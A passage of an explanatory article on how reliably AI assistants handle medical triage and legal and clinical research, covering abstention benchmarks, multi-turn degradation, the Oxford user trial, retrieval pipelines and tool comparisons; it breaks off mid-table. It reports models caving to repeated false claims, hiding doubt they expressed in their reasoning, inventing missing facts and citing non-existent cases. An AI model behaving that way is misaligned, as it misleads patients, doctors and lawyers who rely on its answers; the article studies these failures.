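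Precision was generally high, so the models rarely abstained when they should have answered. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so that little differed except the reasoning training. Surprisingly, abstention was 24% lower on average after that training, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on. When one of the reasoning models, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. It often made up the missing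 fact and carried on.

The written reasoning contained more doubt than the final answers. A model could write partway through that a quantity was missing and still answer with a number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to report it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is responsible, because it favours definite answers much as right-or-wrong grading favours guessing. They have some direct evidence from the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. These models abstained less often after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

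Two reasoning models are a small sample, and both are open models built on other models from 2024. Giving OpenAI's o1 more reasoning effort had mixed effects. A small language model judged which responses counted as abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Performance also depends heavily on the kind of flaw in the question. In Golsefid's altered arithmetic problems, models such as o4-mini nearly always pointed out missing information but rarely noticed an impossible premise. A triage assistant could therefore be good at asking for a child's weight and still recommend an antibiotic for flu.

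A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, can help somewhat. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one describing the situations in which the model should not answer. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. A health service could adopt such a prompt in an afternoon, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

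### Information that arrives in pieces

When the assistant asks the patient questions, the facts arrive over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this by splitting benchmark questions into pieces. In one example, from GSM8K, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60.

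Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 8 melt, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours to reach 60. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages mention the sister, the hourly rate of 20, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last message will say 3 hours and then have to abandon that answer.

Laban and colleagues divided 600 such tasks of six kinds, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each format, which made more than 200,000 conversations. These are average scores out of 100 for four of the models:

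| Model | Programming, whole | In pieces | Database, whole | In pieces | Arithmetic, whole | In pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 72.6 | 93.0 | 46.0 | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 68.1 | 97.3 | 43.8 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 53.0 | 92.0 | 35.4 | 81.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.4 | 21.7 | 64.1 | 25.9 | 63.9 | 37.4 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39%. Rewording the questions to split them into pieces explains little of this drop, because models kept about 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces at once as a list. Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fared no better than the rest. Laban and colleagues varied the number of pieces only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose scores fell even when questions were split into just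 two.

They split the loss into two parts. Aptitude is a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile of the ten), and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th percentile minus the 10th). Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. These measures are coarse on tasks marked simply right or wrong. With the usual way of computing percentiles, a model that solves a problem in two to eight of its ten runs gets full marks for aptitude and the worst possible score for unreliability. The result does show that failures vary between runs and don't always occur on the same problems, but this is of little help to a patient, who has only one conversation.

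Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to four behaviors. Models offer a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then rely on that attempt when new facts arrive. They give too much weight to the first and last messages compared with those in the middle. They also write long replies, which introduce assumptions that later get confused with what the user said. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average.

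Repeating the facts improves scores on tasks divided across several messages. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when given the whole task at once and 59.1 when the task was divided. When the user restated everything in one last message, it scored 76.6, recovering about half of the loss. In real use nobody knows which message will be the last, so Laban and colleagues also tried restating all the earlier facts in every message, which gave 65.3. Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words narrowed the gap between good and bad runs much less than it does for single questions. The gap was still around 30 points when the randomness of both the model and the simulated user was set to zero.

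Laban and colleagues expect the loss to be greater in real use, because their experiment made things easier for the models in some ways. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so a model could guess repeatedly without penalty, and the user always supplied every necessary fact in the end. But the loss could also be smaller with real users, since one who read "3 hours" might object that snowballs melt, whereas the simulated user just revealed the next piece. The models tested are also from early 2025 or before, so the size of the loss in current models may be quite different.

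### Holding an answer under pressure

Real users sometimes raise mistaken objections. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona studied this in a 2026 *Scientific Reports* paper, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. They tested seven models, all from January 2025 or earlier.

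Each model gave 5,000 replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the falsehood in four of its replies (0.08%), and GPT-3.5 did so in 12.3%. GPT-3.5 accepted 3 of the 100 statements at the first attempt and 18 at the fiftieth. But in 34 of its 100 conversations, according to Financial Express, it alternated between rejecting and accepting the same claim, so what a user ended up believing would depend on when they stopped asking.

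A second experiment replaced plain repetition with 33 increasingly forceful messages, from mild disagreement to insults. Inc. Russia reports that most models agreed with the falsehoods less often than under plain repetition. GPT-3.5's rate dropped from 12.3% to 2.6%. This may be because the false statement appeared only periodically among the arguments. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception. Its rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, but it often replied with sarcasm, and the people classifying its replies couldn't always tell whether it agreed.

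Rodriguez and colleagues then showed each model, in a new conversation, the replies in which it had affirmed a falsehood. Four of the seven models corrected all of theirs. GPT-3.5 corrected 32%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. So for most of these models, the error came from the conversation rather than a lack of knowledge.

Asking a model to think again within the same conversation is less effective. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared several kinds of conversation that all ended with the same prompt, meant to reset the question. They differed only in what had come before:

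| Earlier in the conversation | Share of cases in which the model then gave the wrong answer in question |
|---|---|
| Nothing misleading | 9.9% |
| The wrong answer quoted as a false claim | 15.1% |
| The wrong answer explicitly called false | 17.9% |
| The wrong answer mentioned neutrally | 27.7% |
| The user argued for the wrong answer | 41.2% |

Each row covers 7,000 cases. Pressure from the user did the most harm, but a neutral mention accounts for over half of the increase, so some of the apparent sycophancy is probably just the influence of text already in the conversation. The models adopted plausible wrong answers most often, but they also adopted 23.3% of the third they had originally considered least likely, which had an average probability of one in 10,000. A patient who has spent ten minutes insisting that his chest pain is indigestion would do better to start a new conversation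 than to ask the assistant to reconsider.

A user can also mislead a model without arguing. Ashique KhudaBukhsh of the Rochester Institute of Technology, in an article republished by Stuff (2026), recalls asking ChatGPT about the scene in *Good Will Hunting* that refers to Hitler. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one in convincing detail. His group then asked five models more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. As RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* explains, each model produced true and false statements, checked them, and then faced a user who nudged it toward a different verdict. None of the five stuck to its own verdicts throughout, though Claude resisted best.

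The newest models tested look considerably better at resisting pressure. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla) describes attempts to manoeuvre models into abandoning well-established claims in five domains. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted in all five. This suggests that these models can withstand blunt attempts to argue them out of claims they firmly hold. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle a vague symptom, where they have no firm answer to defend and must rely mostly on the patient's own account.

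The assistant should still be willing to change its answer, since the patient is sometimes right. Suppose it advises 100 patients, 90 of them correctly, and all 100 object. If it abandons a fifth of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, it ends with 77 right (90 − 18 + 5). If it never changes an answer, it stays at 90, but the ten patients who were right to object are left with wrong advice. A test of pushback has to count both kinds of change. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (A*STAR, 2026) describes a training method that accounts for both by mixing examples in which the user's argument is misleading with examples in which it is sound.

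### The Oxford trial

All of these experiments used scripted or simulated users. Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, and registered its main design and analysis plan in advance. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and all agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, working separately, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

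The study randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group with no assigned model. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge. All participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

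The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Choosing the right action was harder for them.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in the user's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
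| Model alone: chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group was as good as the people with a model at choosing an action, and better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs, which puts its success rate below 48%. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

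The first three rows show that the rate fell from about 95% for the model alone to 69% for the model in conversation, on average. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a narrow reply.

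The models also made mistakes. In two conversations the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details, which resembles what Laban and colleagues saw. In two others it focused on a minor word in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

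The second loss was bigger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users named one at the end, so at least half of the useful suggestions were lost after the model made them. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

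The headline comparison, 94.9% against 34.5%, overstates how well the models did, because a response counted as a success if it named any one condition on the doctors' list. Choosing the right action matters most in triage, and the models alone did so only 56.3% of the time. Accuracy fell by at least 12 points in conversations with users, which is a serious drop, but the models' own accuracy was already too low for triage.

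### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted users' poor results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. Models nearly always scored higher on these questions than users did on the scenarios with the same models, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

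The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model told to act as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Across scenarios, results with simulated patients only weakly predicted which action real people chose, and did not predict whether they named a relevant condition.

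Simulated patients presumably describe their symptoms completely and in the right words, because they have the scenario in front of them and are good at summarizing text. The same doubt applies to the snowball experiment, whose user was also a language model. Its finding that models tend to keep their early answers probably holds with real users, because it concerns the models' own behavior, but there is no reason to expect the same 39% loss.

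The trial has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario without pain or fear, and a frightened person might describe symptoms worse or take advice more seriously. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people already know something about. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using three models that are now long out of date. Newer models would almost certainly do better alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help users or just widen the gap. Better models could plausibly fix part of the first loss by asking about missing symptoms, as a doctor does. More medical knowledge does little to fix the second loss, which depends on how the model presents its advice.

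### What users take as a sign of confidence

A user choosing between two suggestions needs to know how likely each one is. Most assistants don't provide this information, so people judge by other signs. One participant in the Oxford trial explained their decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The manner of the reply is one such sign. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes two preregistered experiments in which people rated the credibility of accurate and partly inaccurate information that seemed to come from a chat assistant, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. People rated information as more credible when it was presented conversationally. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes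 a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a reply to a person's exact question feels tailor-made.

A model can sound friendly and fluent whether or not its answer is right, so users can be poorly calibrated even when the model's internal confidence is accurate. Suppose the triage assistant computes a confidence of 95% for half of its patients and 60% for the other half, and both figures are accurate. Its advice is then right 77.5% of the time. If it writes to all the patients in the same assured tone and leaves each of them 90% sure, they are overconfident by 12.5 percentage points. The assistant's internal confidence has an AUROC of about 0.75, but the patients' confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same for good and bad advice.

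The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* similarly included uncertainty in their reasoning but left it out of their final answers. For some decisions, a health service can avoid this problem by having its software apply the confidence threshold and refer doubtful cases, so that patients don't have to judge confidence from the wording of an answer. Patients still decide whether to follow advice that meets the threshold. A probability beside each suggestion might have helped the Oxford participants with that decision, since they chose among suggestions almost at random, but the trial didn't test this.

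Liao and Sundar tried a different remedy, a website where people could check what the chatbot had told them, and it made users more sceptical. Scepticism reduces overconfidence, but it helps patients choose only if they mainly doubt the wrong answers. If a tool made people doubt all answers equally, their AUROC would stay at 0.5, and some would ignore correct advice to call an ambulance.

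## Answers grounded in retrieved documents

An assistant's answer is easier to check when it comes with its sources. Most tools that provide sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents, gives the model the passages that seem most relevant, and has it write an answer that cites them. RAG helps prevent made-up answers, though companies that sell research tools to lawyers have overstated this by promoting it as a cure. An answer can still go wrong at any step between the question and the citation.

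### One question from search to citation

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant how much of a certain diabetes drug she can give a 70-year-old with poor kidney function. The current guideline, from 2025, limits the dose to 1,000 mg a day for patients with poor kidney function and 2,000 mg for everyone else. The 2019 edition set the limit at 2,000 mg for everyone.

The software first turns her message into a search query, often by using a model to rewrite it. If the rewritten query contains only the name of the drug and "maximum daily dose", it no longer mentions the kidneys, and the later steps will produce an answer to a different question.

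The software then searches the collection. The developer has already cut every document into short passages and computed a list of numbers for each one, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software computes a list for the query in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest numbers, say 20 of them. It will retrieve 20 even if nobody added the 2025 guideline to the collection, because some passages are always the closest.

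*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much a missing source matters. Nine doctors graded several systems' answers to 50 clinical questions. One of the systems was OpenEvidence, a RAG tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. It gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 10 of the 27 questions on which published studies existed, but to only 2 of the 23 on which the researchers had found none. The systems are old, the graders knew which system had written each answer, and many of the researchers worked for Atropos Health, whose product performed best.

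After the search, the software keeps the few passages that look most useful. The 2019 limit may rank above the 2025 one only because its wording is closer to the query. If the software keeps both, the model needs the dates to resolve the conflict, but the developer may have lost them when splitting up the documents. Sometimes two current guidelines disagree, and a good answer describes the disagreement.

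When the model writes its answer, it can misread a passage, for example by turning "1,000 mg a day" into "1,000 mg twice a day". It can also ignore the passage and write the 2019 limit from memory.

Finally, the model or the software attaches citations. The sentence about the dose may be correct but link to the guideline's page on diet. Or it may make two claims, only one of which is on the cited page.

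A doctor who opens the cited page can catch a misreading or a bad citation, but is much less likely to notice that a source is missing or outdated, because the page will support the answer.

### Truth, support and sufficiency

Evaluators of RAG systems measure three different things, and reports often mix them up. An answer is true if it matches the facts. It is supported if the retrieved passages state or imply it. The passages are sufficient if they contain enough information to answer the question at all. With the diabetes drug, where the true limit is 1,000 mg, all of these can happen:

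| Passage the model receives | Its answer | True? | Supported? | Passage sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 limit for poor kidney function | 1,000 mg | yes | yes | yes |
| 2025 limit for poor kidney function | 2,000 mg | no | no | yes |
| 2019 limit for everyone | 2,000 mg | no | yes | yes |
| 2019 limit for everyone | 1,000 mg | yes | no | yes |
| "Use a lower dose in kidney disease" | 1,000 mg | yes | no | no |
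| "Use a lower dose in kidney disease" | 2,000 mg | no | no | no |

These are the only possible combinations, since passages that support an answer are also sufficient for one. An evaluator who checked only support would accept the third answer, which could harm the patient. One who checked only truth would accept the fifth, although the doctor can't confirm it from the source she was given.

The measures also require different information. An evaluator needs an expert or an answer key to check whether an answer is true, and the retrieved documents to check whether they support it. Sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, so software can estimate it before the model responds and use the result to decide whether the model should answer.

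### When the passages are not enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed this notion of sufficiency in *Sufficient Context* and tested how models behave with sufficient and insufficient passages. They call passages sufficient if some plausible answer exists given the information in them. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition deliberately allows the passage to be wrong, so the 2019 guideline counts as sufficient.

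Researchers labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, according to whether the passages supplied with each question were sufficient to answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, reproduced 93% of the labels, so they used it to sort questions from three benchmarks in the same way. In Musique, where each question requires combining facts from two to four passages, the passages that came with the benchmark didn't contain enough information to answer 55.4% of the questions. Raising the limit on supplied text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens had practically no effect on how many questions had sufficient passages.

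Adding passages made the models answer more questions correctly, and it also made them abstain less often:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this fall is desirable, since retrieval is meant to let a model answer questions that it otherwise couldn't. But when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suspect that any text on the topic makes a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer. Even when the passages were sufficient, wrong answers were usually more common than abstentions. In some cases the model failed to combine facts from different passages or got the arithmetic wrong.

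Software that refused to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would also withhold many correct answers, because the models were right on 35 to 62% of those questions. Often they could answer without the passages. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right, and sometimes the passages contained the one fact the model lacked.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the language model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. They fitted a small statistical model to predict errors from both, and had the system abstain when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, a smaller Google model, compared with using the language model's confidence alone. For Gemma on Musique it made no difference, because the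 fitted weight on sufficiency was zero. They also trained models on examples where the right response was "I don't know", but the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

Whether to allow answers that the retrieved documents don't support depends on the use. In a quiz, a right answer from memory is as good as any other. But a doctor looking up a dose needs to be able to check it, and if the assistant gives her a remembered number next to a link to a guideline that doesn't contain it, she may reasonably conclude that the number is made up. It would be better for the assistant to say that the number does not come from the guideline.

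### Legal research tools

Lawyers have long had large, well-maintained document collections to search, which should make law a good setting for RAG. In promoting their products in 2023, Casetext described RAG as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, report the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools by outside researchers. The Stanford team tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, the general chatbot used for comparison, hallucinated more often, but the legal tools still fell far short of what the companies had advertised.

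LexisNexis could defend its promise on a narrow reading, because the promise covered only citations, not whole answers. A tool that cites only real cases can still misstate what the judges decided. The promise is therefore of little help to a lawyer, since a misstated case is harder to catch than an invented one. She can catch an invented case by searching for it, but she has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support her argument.

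If a lawyer asks five questions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one hallucinated answer is about 61% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher.

The figures describe products from 2024, and current versions may be much better. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives the 17 to 33% range as evidence that legal research systems hallucinate, citing the study's 2025 law journal version. The range gives a buyer in 2026 reason to test a product, but it isn't a reliable estimate of that product's error rate.

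Court decisions provide some newer but weaker evidence. In three decisions from 28 and 29 April 2026, courts fined lawyers between $1,001 and $2,500 after they filed documents with fabricated cases. A public database of such decisions lists the tools as LexisNexis, LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. These entries don't establish that retrieval failed, because a lawyer might have used a drafting feature that doesn't search or pasted in text from another chatbot. A lawyer facing a fine also has a motive to blame a reputable product.

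### Court cases with fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, compiles the database. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated content, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. According to Vaquill, an AI vendor that follows the database, it held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

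Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database attributes fabricated citations to both the prosecutor and the judge. A court in Québec annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that didn't exist. In 6 of the 50 latest decisions the database listed in early May 2026, the only recorded faults were false quotations or misdescribed cases, which software that checks only whether a case exists would have missed.

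But the count gives no error rate. That would be

error rate = AI-assisted filings with false citations / all AI-assisted filings

and nobody knows the denominator. If lawyers and litigants worldwide had made 100,000 filings with the help of AI, 2,184 cases would be about 2.2% of them. With 10 million filings, it would be 0.02%.

The numerator is incomplete as well. A false citation enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. If judges start checking citations more carefully, the count will rise even if the tools are improving. It will also rise if more people use AI and the error rate per user stays the same.

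The growth of the database is therefore hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. About 90% of those decisions were written that year, which is fewer than two a day. By early May 2026 the total had reached 1,398, having grown by roughly five a day, and it kept growing at about that pace until October. The pace may have levelled off because the tools or the lawyers got better, or because one man and his contributors can process only so many decisions.

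For the same reason, the database can't be used to rank tools. A chatbot with many users will appear more often than a legal product with few, even if the chatbot is more accurate. Most entries also don't name a tool. The mix of users would affect a ranking too. Of the 50 decisions above, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers, and the two groups probably use different tools and check their output differently.

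### Two comparisons of clinical tools

Two comparisons from the summer of 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether doctors do better with a specialized tool or a general model. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published the first in *Nature Medicine* in June. It compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a tool from the publisher of a widely used medical reference, with three general models.

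Dennstädt reports the main results in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise. The systems answered 500 MedQA exam questions and 500 tasks from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores medical answers against criteria written by doctors. They also answered 100 anonymized questions that doctors at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's own GPT system. Twelve doctors scored those answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

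| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, scored 3.27 on the real questions, about the same as the two products made for doctors. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of those questions, compared with 1 to 3% for the general models. Some of those refusals may have been appropriate, but a scale of this kind gives no credit for them. The doctors' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems.

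The second comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), came out soon afterwards. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Practising doctors saw two unlabelled answers side by side and judged which was better on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. The main result is each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over its three opponents.

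| System | Win difference, accuracy | Win difference, clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence also led on the other three criteria. Many comparisons were ties, so its lead is smaller than it may look. Against Claude Opus 4.8, for example, doctors judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate 38.1% of the time.

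The two studies differed in almost every part of their design:

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | Doctors using a GPT system at one hospital | Doctors across the United States using OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 doctors, three per answer | 149 doctors in 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Each answer scored separately | Two answers compared |
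| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web search for the general models | Not stated in press accounts | On |
| Questions published | Samples only | All |
| OpenEvidence's role | Tested product; disputes the study | Tested product; ran the survey and paid the graders |

### Conflicts of interest

Both studies have been criticized over possible conflicts of interest. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in a medical journal, reports OpenEvidence's allegation that the NYU team had asked for access to its software to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper followed after the company refused. OpenEvidence has called for a retraction. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal and his institution require. The allegation has some relevance because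 the researchers suggest that hospitals build models on their own data and use them alongside general ones, a recommendation reported in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

None of the researchers in the second study works for OpenEvidence, and they fixed the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. But the company emailed the survey to 12,000 doctors, and only 149 (1.2%) completed it. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence also led among those who didn't, but by less. The questions and answers are published, so anyone can check the grading, which is an advantage over the NYU study, but nobody can tell from them how the other 98.8% of doctors would have voted.

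OpenEvidence's objections to the benchmarks are partly sound. It argues that general models have seen MedQA questions in training, and Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, reports its complaint that one of its answers lost 20% on HealthBench over an email header. The journal's reviewers had similar worries about circular benchmarks, so the NYU team added the 100 real questions. But the company had itself relied on exam questions the year before, when it announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. In the NYU study it scored 89.6% on questions in the style of that exam.

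### What could explain the reversal

Newer general models can't be the reason, since they should have done better against OpenEvidence, and they did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of OpenEvidence in the first study, which used a preview version, but behind it in the second. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies. Prasad (2026), in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, points out that the NYU team tested the systems in autumn 2025 and February 2026. Feng and colleagues used the version of 15 June 2026. The company publishes no version numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much had changed.

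Where the questions came from is a plausible cause, because each type of tool did best on questions from its own kind of users. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors do the same, a sample of questions from OpenEvidence will contain more look-ups, which suit retrieval, and a sample from a hospital chatbot will contain more questions that require reasoning.

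This can't be the whole explanation, though, since both studies also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model on it, but when Feng and colleagues had doctors compare answers to HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence was ahead again, with a win difference of 14.1 points on accuracy. The samples of questions may have differed, but the grading is a likelier cause. The NYU team had a panel of three AI models grade answers against the benchmark's criteria, while Feng and colleagues asked doctors which answer they preferred. The fixed criteria may matter more than who applies them, since AI judges generally agreed with the doctors on which system was best when Feng and colleagues gave them the side-by-side comparisons.

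Length also affected the doctors' judgements. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won more comparisons on accuracy than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Being short doesn't make an answer less accurate, and a busy doctor might prefer a short one. Feng and colleagues did little to adapt their prompts for medicine, so a hospital could probably improve GPT-5.5's result just by asking for more detail.

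The doctors did not agree closely with each other either. Two doctors who rated the same pair of answers were within one step of each other on a five-step scale about three quarters of the time, but random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. On a measure where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement, they scored 23 to 38% on most criteria and 9% on ease of verification.

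Neither grading scale measured whether each cited document supports the sentence it is attached to, which is the most important gap for a RAG tool. OpenEvidence's biggest lead in the second study, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, but the doctors who gave those ratings saw the answers without the citations. Results were similar among doctors who saw the citations, but the median rating took 127 seconds, which is barely enough time to read two answers, let alone open their sources. A hospital choosing between these tools could fill the gap by running a few hundred of its own doctors' questions and paying specialists to open every citation and look for newer guidelines that the tool missed.

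## What search and code execution do to confidence

A doctor who has no time to open the citations has to rely on the assistant's confidence, and a search can change that confidence as well as the answer. Suppose the health service tests its assistant on 100 questions, first without search and then with it:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60, all at 90% confidence | 80, all at 95% |
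| Wrong answers | 40, all at 60% confidence | 20, all at 95% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 18 points | 15 points |
| Errors above an 80% threshold | 0 | 20 |

Search halves the number of errors from 40 to 20 and slightly reduces overconfidence, but AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. Without search, the service could catch all 40 errors by referring every answer with confidence below 80%, whereas with search it can't catch any of the remaining 20.

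This could happen if a model has low confidence when it doesn't know something but becomes more confident once it has some text on the topic, as Joren and colleagues suspected.

### Search and code compared

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Confidence Dichotomy* whether the effect depends on the type of tool. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in three setups: with no tool, with a prompt telling it to use one, and with both a prompt and reinforcement learning to train it in tool use.

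The evidence tool searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model used it on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, and on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different articles. The verification tool ran Python code for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and MATH-500, an easier set. To compare the three setups on the same questions, the researchers measured confidence only on those the model got wrong in all three.

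| Test and tool | Accuracy: no tool | Prompted | Trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
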